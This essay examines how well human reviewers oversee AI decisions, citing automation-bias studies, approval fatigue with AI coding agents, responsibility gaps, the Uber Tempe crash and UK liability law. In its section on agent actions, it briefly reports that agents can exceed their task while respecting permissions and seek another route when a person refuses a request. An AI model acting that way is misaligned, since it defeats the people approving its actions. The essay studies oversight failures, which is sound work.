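Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals twice reviewed the same 200 knee MRI cases for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The two rounds were 14 days apart and in random order. The screen showed how confident the AI was, and the researchers warned all the clinicians beforehand not to rely on it when its confidence was low.

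Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. But in 132 of the 290 mistakes that clinicians made with the AI, they had diagnosed the case correctly without it, and a wrong AI diagnosis then misled them. This happened to specialists too, though less often than to clinicians without sports medicine training. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they are biased is a poor test of bias.

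In the published results, the AI was wrong in about 9.1% of readings. Clinicians corrected about 67% of those errors and changed about 0.7% of the AI's correct diagnoses to wrong ones, so their review cut the error rate by more than half, to 3.6%. Automation bias still reduced the benefit. On the cases the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 77% of the time when working alone but only 67% of the time when shown its wrong diagnosis.

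These are favourable conditions for review. The clinicians had the scan and the patient's history and could reach a diagnosis on their own, which the Manila reviewer cannot do with a score and a map. The AI also erred fairly often, in about one case in eleven. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company.

In trials, doctors made less accurate diagnoses when the AI's advice contained planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared 22 doctors who received correct advice from a chatbot with 22 who received some flawed advice. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, although all the doctors had training in AI. Explaining the AI's predictions offers limited protection against its errors. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Sarah Jabbour's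 team found that systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them.

### Biased advice about jobs and loans

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals would correct a model that discriminates. The study came from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The team first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would work productively or repay a loan. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

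In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model, or no advice. The researchers told those who got advice which kind of model it came from. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair models they no longer did, and with the generic models they discriminated against women and Italians. Yet they did not follow either kind of model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm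 aversion rather than automation bias. Reviewers can evidently reject much of a model's advice and still reproduce its bias, so a high override rate does not guarantee that their decisions are free of discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair models partly to suit their own prejudices. The evidence for this is mixed, because participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants explained their choices differently, saying that they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know how their decisions had turned out and when they should override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers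 data on their own performance and possible biases.

### What the combined experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between set options, as reviewers do.

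When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, and about the birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

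Wilson and colleagues go too far in inferring from these results that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss is relative to the AI alone, and people gained more from AI help when the AI outperformed them. A better model can improve the joint result while making the human's contribution to it negative.

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older systems that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 it covered 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 measurements, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so the gap has not clearly grown. Results were better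 where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, but it counts against the usual arrangement, in which the machine makes a complete decision and a person checks it.

The right comparison depends on what would happen without the reviewer. If the law or the deployer would never let a machine decide alone, the relevant finding is that people perform better with AI than without it. If cases would otherwise be closed automatically and the reviewer is there as a safeguard, the relevant comparison is with the AI alone, and on average a reviewer working with AI performs worse than that.

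### Policies that assume review works

Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by approach. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and ten of those concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found that the documents rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies require, and those that do usually express doubts.

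Green argues that a promise of human oversight also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to shift accountability for its errors onto junior staff.

Some of Green's examples show people trusting the machine too much. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Other examples show people making poor decisions when they depart from the machine's advice. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The racial disparity is strong evidence against unguided discretion, but the detentions by themselves are weaker evidence, because a judge may know something about a defendant that the score leaves out. As an exception, Green cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many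 of their algorithm's errors.

The UK, EU and California texts compared earlier set no standard for how many errors a reviewer must catch. Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify it in writing, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. The agency would therefore have to estimate the formula's *d* and *f* before relying on them. This would be demanding for a small council, and a pilot with attentive volunteers could overstate how well reviewers catch errors. But it would still have revealed, before any courier lost an account, that the reviewer had only two buttons and no restaurant records.

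### When review improves results

People add most when they know something the machine does not. In one experiment, radiologists performed better when they had patient information that the AI lacked, but seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. They gave those predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The economists who ran the experiment concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI, not both. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reaches a compatible view from a case study of lending, where it considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

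Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In the knee study, at least 77% of the AI's errors would then have shown up as disagreements with the clinician. But when only one of the two was right, it was the AI about 60% of the time, so a clinician who always kept her first answer would have done worse than the AI alone. Independent judgement therefore needs a good way to resolve disagreements, such as a second reader or a further test.

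A gentler option is to hide the machine's answer where it tends to mislead. In a simulation based on the existing readings, the knee researchers estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans would cut the cases of automation bias by 41.7% and the useful corrections by only 3.2%. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) have since studied a similar approach in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* and report that it can improve joint performance.

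Warnings seem to work better when they concern the case at hand. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with chatbot advice, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. The method will fail where all the models make the same mistake.

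The evidence for allowing more time is less direct. *Check the box!*, a study of software that screens job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the software's output, and thorough verification takes time. Motivation may matter too. Dratsch, a researcher who studied automation bias in mammography, told RSNA, a North American radiology society, that feeling accountable for their own decisions can help users. That would help the Manila reviewer only if her employer held her accountable for wrongful closures as well as for disagreeing with the score.

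### When there are too many actions to approve

An AI agent carries out a task as a long series of actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. Suppose the platform buys an agent that investigates each fraud flag by fetching restaurant records, comparing routes and writing to the courier. If each flag takes 15 actions and a person must approve every one, the day's 200 flags produce 3,000 approval requests. The ten reviewers, who had 21 minutes for each courier, would have 84 seconds for each request.

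Programmers already review the actions of AI coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a more informative test, which used dangerous commands, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which is not subject to fatigue, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. A full comparison would also require the number of safe commands each blocked.

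*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A person who approves a routine-looking command to run a script, for example, also approves whatever the script contains. Paying more attention would not have helped much in those 31 cases, because the request lacked the necessary information.

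Designers have responded by asking people less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. It blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. If the filter classes a harmful action as low-risk, no person sees it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that rules users write in advance may not fit later situations.

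People can also approve a plan instead of its individual steps. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single requests by reflex. Users may instead reject plans because plans give them more to disagree with. Approving a plan also doesn't determine what the agent does next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that an agent can respect every permission and still go beyond its task, and that agents look for another way when a person refuses a request.

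The platform could let its agent look up records freely, but forbid it to delete anything and require a person to decide every closure. Reviewers would again have 21 minutes per courier, and the restaurant's records would be in the file, but the agent would have chosen and summarised the evidence. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors at the New York hospital system edited AI-written patient summaries less than physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts. If the agent fetched records for the wrong evening and summarised them fluently, the reviewer would miss the mistake unless they could open the originals and see what the agent had done. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who use such agents, found that only 20% logged or audited the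 agents' actions.

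## Who is morally responsible for a reviewed decision

Reviewers often miss errors for reasons that other people control, such as what the screen shows and how many flags arrive in a day. This makes it hard to say who deserves blame when an honest courier loses her account. The reviewer approved the closure but may have had no way to know the flag was wrong, and the people who built and bought the system never looked at the courier's case. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is to blame in such cases.

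### The responsibility-gap argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines. People who use a machine as its manual directs are responsible for the results, because the manual tells them what the machine will do. If the machine does something the manual does not cover, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

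Matthias argues that nobody may be responsible for what a machine does if it keeps learning while in use. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias holds people responsible only if they know the facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among alternatives, and nobody met those conditions for this wait.

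Matthias rejected the idea that a human checker would close the gap. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he argued that the program was meant for places without experts, and that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert. However, a company can also use a machine to shorten the expert's work. The delivery platform has both a model and reviewers because a reviewer who starts from a score needs minutes, while an investigator might need a day.

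Applied to reviewed decisions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a wrong decision only if they had the power to change it and were able to know that it was wrong.
2. A hurried reviewer can change the decision but cannot know that it is wrong.
3. The developer and the deployer did not decide the case.
4. Nobody else took part.

Therefore nobody deserves blame. This version of the argument does not require a machine that learns, because the way the companies divided the work would create the gap even if the platform's model were fixed and thoroughly tested. It rests on the unstated assumption that only those who decide a case can deserve blame for its outcome.

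### Could the reviewer have known?

Suppose the Manila reviewer has 21 minutes for a flag, and the map shows the courier standing outside the same restaurant on all six evenings, but she presses "confirm" after ten seconds without looking at the map. Her approval is negligent. She does not know that the flag is wrong, but that is a poor excuse because she could easily have found out by checking.

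If the screen shows only a score, more care would not help the reviewer, and the argument's claim about her is true. But she may still know that she is signing for checks she has not made, which is relevant to her responsibility. Suppose 600 flags arrive in a day, ten reviewers handle 60 each, and 5% of flags are wrong. If she confirms all of hers, about three honest couriers will lose their accounts that day, though she cannot tell which three.

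That knowledge may give her a duty to refuse the task. Her confirmation is useful to others only as a sign that somebody examined the case. Similarly, an engineer should not certify a bridge she has had no chance to inspect, however tight the schedule. But if the reviewer refuses, she might lose her job, and the next reviewer would probably confirm the same flags. She also has no button to abstain. If she rejects all 60 flags because she cannot verify them, the 57 dishonest couriers among them will keep working.

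*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) distinguishes options that are merely unattractive from "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. By that standard, a reviewer who would lose her job for refusing still has a real option to refuse. But the prospect of losing her job considerably reduces her blame if she does not.

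A smaller duty is easier to defend. She can tell her supervisor that the screen does not contain enough information to decide, which is less of a burden on her. If the supervisor reads the message and does nothing, much of the blame for the next day's wrongful closures shifts to the supervisor. The platform could also add a third button that keeps the account open and sends the case for investigation. A reviewer who had that button and still confirmed flags without enough information would have little excuse.

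### Blame for earlier choices

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, yet people blame the driver for drinking before setting off. The same reasoning applies to a deployer that did not decide the courier's case. Suppose that, some weeks before the closure, a manager at the platform lowered the threshold, knowing that flags would triple and leave the ten reviewers only seven minutes per case. The manager could instead have kept the old threshold, hired 20 more reviewers or left accounts open until someone had checked them properly. A manager who did none of these things had the power and knowledge that blame requires at the time of that decision.

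The manager could not have foreseen that this particular courier would lose her account. But a builder who throws bricks from a roof into a busy street is to blame for the injury even if he doesn't know who is walking below. Matthias argues that statistics cannot settle the question of responsibility, because the fact that 97% of lifts perform close to their best does not guarantee that a given lift will. This is correct about predicting one event, but a person who decides to expose others to a risk bases that decision on such figures. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point, but it is close to the main one in the courier's case.

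The developer's designers may be to blame in the same way if they knew reviewers would need the reasons for a score but left them off the screen.

In some remaining cases, a courier suffers a wrongful closure although everyone took reasonable care. Suppose the threshold has not changed, the reviewer has 21 minutes and she telephones the restaurant, whose new till has been recording the wrong handover times without anyone noticing. The records contradict the courier, so the reviewer confirms the flag. This is a familiar kind of responsibility gap. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody blames the technician, and society shares the loss.

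The argument therefore fails in most of the worrying cases, because when reviewers cannot know what they are approving, somebody has usually chosen the quota, screen or staffing that prevents it.

### Many hands

Once earlier choices count, there may be too many people the courier could blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed, rather than putting all the blame on the person at the top or spreading it over the whole organisation.

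In the courier's case, a designer left the reasons off the screen, a manager tripled the flags, the contractor's quality staff marked disagreements with the score as mistakes, and the reviewer ignored the map and approved the closure. Blaming the manager does not automatically excuse the reviewer, even if the closure might not have happened without both of them, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided among the people involved. Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer and a deployer can both be responsible for the same risk if each could have known about it and acted.

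The courier finds nobody to blame in either a case of many hands or a responsibility gap, but the two problems call for different remedies. Better records of who chose what would help with many hands, where several people are at fault and outsiders cannot tell them apart, but they cannot identify a culprit in a responsibility gap, because there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make such an account harder to give.

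### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a failure, blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

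One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They therefore believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Two days earlier, workers had left other valves closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed this either. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

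Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but its report also contrasted good equipment with "human failures". Elish objects that "human error" in such reports usually means the operator's error and leaves out the people who designed the control room or postponed the maintenance, though she does not deny that the operators' mistakes mattered.

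Certification can have the same effect. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the certified machine has not malfunctioned, and only the human is left to blame. The delivery platform could adopt a similar rule by counting its fraud system as working whenever a reviewer has confirmed the flag. Every wrongful closure would then appear in the platform's records as a reviewer's mistake.

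Elish also describes a case in which the press and lawsuits blamed a machine and its manufacturer rather than its operators. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The harm came to light slowly, after months of inquiry, and the technicians had seen a message indicating that the machine had not delivered the dose. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident. A few well-known accidents cannot show how common these zones are, and account closures are neither sudden nor public. The courier does not even know the reviewer's name, so if a reviewer in Manila takes the blame for the system, it will more likely happen in a performance meeting than in a newspaper.

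### The safety driver in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. She was "on the loop", meaning that her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It recognised an emergency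 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the driver take control. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the crash. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off to avoid radar interference.

Baum and Laux give emergency braking as an example of an action a machine takes too fast for a person to correct in the moment, but Uber's design relied on a person to respond in an emergency.

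Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that her phone had been streaming a video for the whole trip, but her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program used by Uber employees (WSIU, 2023). The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

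Vasquez cannot use the hurried reviewer's excuse, because she had a working brake and a clear view of the road, and she would have known about the danger if she had been watching. The board named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash. It wrote that humans are "very poor" at watching an automated system for rare failures, and that they get worse as the system gets better. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at the drivers, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of the tests.

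Only the driver faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor, who had previously worked with Uber, passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and sent the case back for further review of possible charges. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The county attorney's office said she "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets" (BusinessLIVE, 2023).

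Elish, who wrote before the charges, treats the crash as a likely moral crumple zone and questions whether anyone should have had such a role. Her description only partly fits. Boredom and over-reliance are predictable in that role and lessen Vasquez's blame, but she still deserved some, because she put her phone by the console at the start of the trip, before that trip could have bored her. The description does fit in that Vasquez alone faced punishment, although managers at Uber had removed the second person and seldom checked on the one who remained. Polk's one-page letter gives no reasons for clearing the company, and a company can be morally at fault without being criminally liable.

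Uber's changes after the crash also bear on blame. It restored the second operator, installed cameras that warn a driver who looks away for several seconds, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and kept the Volvo's own braking system switched on. These measures were practical within nine months of the crash. The company could have taken at least some of them earlier, since it had used two-person crews until late 2017.

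### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew on the debate over autonomous weapons to propose two conditions for "meaningful human control" of an autonomous system. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and effects, and who understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

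The platform closes accounts to remove dishonest couriers and keep honest ones. If the restaurant had handed over its orders on time and the Paris courier had deliberately wasted the extra minutes, closing her account would have been justified. But the score, the flag and the reviewer's click would have been the same, because no information about the restaurant reached the model or the reviewer's screen. The system therefore does not track the platform's own reasons on the fact that decides whether the courier deserved to lose her account.

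The reviewer does not understand the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, because she knows how little she can check but not how often the model is wrong. The developer has tested the model but may never have seen a reviewer at work. A manager at the platform could find out both how often the model is wrong and how little reviewers can check, and would then satisfy the condition. If no manager has done so, nobody understands the system well enough to answer for it, and whoever had the authority to put someone with that knowledge in charge is to blame for not doing so.

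On this account, a reviewer's click has no special importance. Software that receives the restaurant's records and has a well-informed manager in charge of it may be under meaningful human control without any reviewer, and having ten reviewers does not guarantee such control.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

According to Sterz and colleagues, effective oversight of a system requires four things of the overseer, and nothing more: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Epistemic access is knowing enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, and having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

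The first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) together amount to moral responsibility. An effective overseer must also have the right intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately marks down people of colour meets the first three conditions and is fully responsible, but is useless as a safeguard because their intentions are wrong.

The table applies the conditions to the Manila reviewer on a day with 600 flags.

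| Condition | What the reviewer has | What weakens it | Who could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A "reject" button that keeps the account open | Supervisors who routinely reverse rejections, if there are any | The contractor and the platform |
| Epistemic access | A score and a map | No restaurant records, no error rate, seven minutes per case | The platform and the developer |
| Self-control | A free choice between two buttons | Fatigue by the sixtieth case | The contractor |
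| Fitting intentions | Perhaps a wish to treat couriers fairly | Quality scores that reward agreement with the model | The contractor |

She clearly has some causal power, but she lacks much of the knowledge and may stop meeting the other two conditions during a shift. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. By their account, she is at most partly responsible for the closure, and someone else would have to provide nearly everything that would make her more effective.

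The account is less clear about careless people. It defines epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge, but the term suggests that being able to get that knowledge is enough. A reviewer who ignores a map on her own screen has access without knowledge, as did Vasquez, who could have seen the road. If responsibility requires actual knowledge, neither is responsible, because neither looked. To account for negligence, the condition should be read as covering what people could reasonably have found out.

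Pressure to justify decisions can also undermine the fourth condition. Sterz and colleagues suggest that feeling accountable may make overseers more attentive, but that those who must report each override may let a wrong output stand to avoid filing the report. A platform that wants honest review could ask reviewers for reasons whether they confirm or reject a flag.

The work itself affects reviewers' motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to understand clearly what their role was and how the AI reached its marks, to contribute meaningfully to the work, and to have contact with other overseers. Four small workshops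 cannot show that such changes would help reviewers catch more errors, but the findings make it less plausible that a bored reviewer's loss of interest is purely a fault of character.

### Doubts about the gap, and a defence of it

Some philosophers deny that technology creates responsibility gaps. Daniel Tigard argues that people hold each other responsible in several ways, by judging character, demanding reasons and imposing sanctions, and that they can adapt these responses to new technology, even directing some of them at machines. On this view, the courier can demand that the platform explain itself and put things right, whether or not any individual was careless.

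This is a good reply to Matthias's warning that society's moral framework is at risk. It is a weaker reply to the narrower claim that nobody deserves blame, because a platform can fully explain why it closed a courier's account even when no individual was at fault. The platform is then accountable although nobody is to blame, and a courier who wants her account back may care more about accountability than about blame.

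Peter Königs, a sceptic of another kind, asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be a problem. The first request is hard to meet, as the case of the manager who tripled the flags shows, because what looks like a gap at the reviewer's desk disappears if somebody foresaw the risk. The second is a strong challenge where everyone took care, because the law can compensate victims without finding anyone to blame. It is weaker where a company can create the appearance of a gap by hiring reviewers and giving them nothing to review, because managers who expect to escape blame this way have less reason to improve the screen.

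John Danaher goes further and defends tolerating some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, however much the decision-maker knows. Suppose a housing office has one emergency flat and two families with equal claims. The official who must choose may feel guilty and face anger whichever family they pick. Danaher argues that handing such a choice to a machine can sometimes be worthwhile because it spares people this guilt and anger.

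Adding a reviewer to approve the machine's choice would undo that benefit by returning the burden to a person, who might have no better grounds for choosing than the machine. Danaher's argument may therefore count against human review of some decisions. It does not extend to the courier's case, because the courier either committed fraud or did not, and deciding which required the restaurant's records. Even in the housing office, whoever decides to delegate the choice remains responsible for delegating it.

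### What borders add

A contract can separate the people who know about a problem from the people with the authority to fix it. Suppose the American developer's contract treats the model's error rate as confidential, and the Manila contractor's contract forbids reviewers to contact restaurants or couriers. The developer then knows how often the flags are wrong but cannot reopen an account. The reviewer, who can keep an account open, has no way to find out whether she should. The platform in Ireland has authority over the whole process and can say that neither company told it anything was wrong.

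This division comes from the contracts, which two companies in the same city could also sign. The border makes it harder to overcome, since a reviewer in Manila is unlikely to meet the developer's engineers or the platform's managers by chance. Neither the contracts nor the border excuses the platform, which agreed to the terms. If it accepted a contract that kept it from learning the error rate, its ignorance is as avoidable as that of the reviewer who ignores the map.

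People in different countries may also disagree about who is at fault. Elish limits her conclusions mainly to American perceptions of blame, so her cases do not show whom the public in France or the Philippines would blame for a similar failure. Matthias notes that legal liability in the stranded executive's case depends on each country's product liability law, but the moral question remains even where nobody is legally liable. Sterz and colleagues warn against basing laws on their definition of responsibility, because legal definitions vary between legal systems and cultures.

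The Polish job centres and Australia's Robodebt scheme are evidence that employers' instructions affect how people review decisions, so it would be a mistake to assume that reviewers in Manila confirm flags because their culture makes them more obedient. A platform that blamed its contractor's national culture would be overlooking instructions that it could change.

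## Who is legally liable for a reviewed decision

Suppose the Paris courier could not work for three weeks and lost €1,800. To recover the money, she needs a defendant who is legally liable, which may not be the party who deserves the blame. The reviewer's click can help her by giving her another person to accuse, or hurt her by letting a company argue that somebody else made the decision.

### Careless reviewers and careless companies

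A defendant is negligent if they owed someone a duty of care and harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. American courts often judge what is reasonable with the Learned Hand formula, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to human review.

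Suppose showing restaurant records to the reviewer would cost the platform €4 per flag. One flag in 20 is wrong, the reviewer would catch 40% of the wrong ones by using the records, and a wrongful closure costs a courier €1,800. Spending €4 per flag would then prevent €36 of expected harm (0.05 × 0.4 × €1,800), so leaving the records out looks negligent.

The formula gives a different result for the reviewer, because she cannot get the records. Htin similarly argues that the burden of checking is effectively infinite for doctors who must check an AI that detects patterns invisible to the human eye. But looking at the map on her own screen would have taken the reviewer very little effort, so she has no excuse under the formula if she ignored it.

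An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, considered how this rule applies to AI in a legal statement published on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI tool, because a tool is not a person, but an employer can be liable for an employee who uses one. Having an employee review a decision can therefore give a courier harmed by it a claim that full automation would not.

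That claim succeeds only if the reviewer did something wrong. If she could not have known that the flag was mistaken, she did nothing wrong for which her employer could be liable, and the courier must instead show that a company organised the review carelessly.

Outsourcing further complicates liability, because the Manila reviewer works for the contractor and a company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence. English law makes an exception for "non-delegable" duties, which an organisation keeps even when it pays someone else to perform them. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the Taskforce's final statement, unlike its consultation draft, discusses these duties and gives healthcare as a sector where they may apply. A courier suing over an account closure would be asking the court to extend them to such cases.

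English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant, and many American courts follow a similar rule. A courier in London who has lost only earnings could therefore fail in a negligence claim even if the platform was careless. French law has no general bar on recovering such losses.

### What the UK Taskforce concluded

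*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the Taskforce's statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers unintended harm and concludes that existing English law can deal with it without a special AI regime. As Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) summarises it, lawyers should look first to the contracts between the parties, then to negligence where no contract covers the loss. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes.

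The final version also discusses "material contribution" to harm, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*. A claimant must normally prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach, but under this approach it is sometimes enough that the breach contributed materially. This could matter where a designer left the reasons for a score off the screen and a reviewer then hurried, since either failure might have been enough to close the account. But English courts have used the approach mainly for illness and physical injury, and the courier has suffered neither.

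The Taskforce is probably right that English law has the necessary concepts, but a courier also needs evidence, and the companies hold most of it.

### Software as a product

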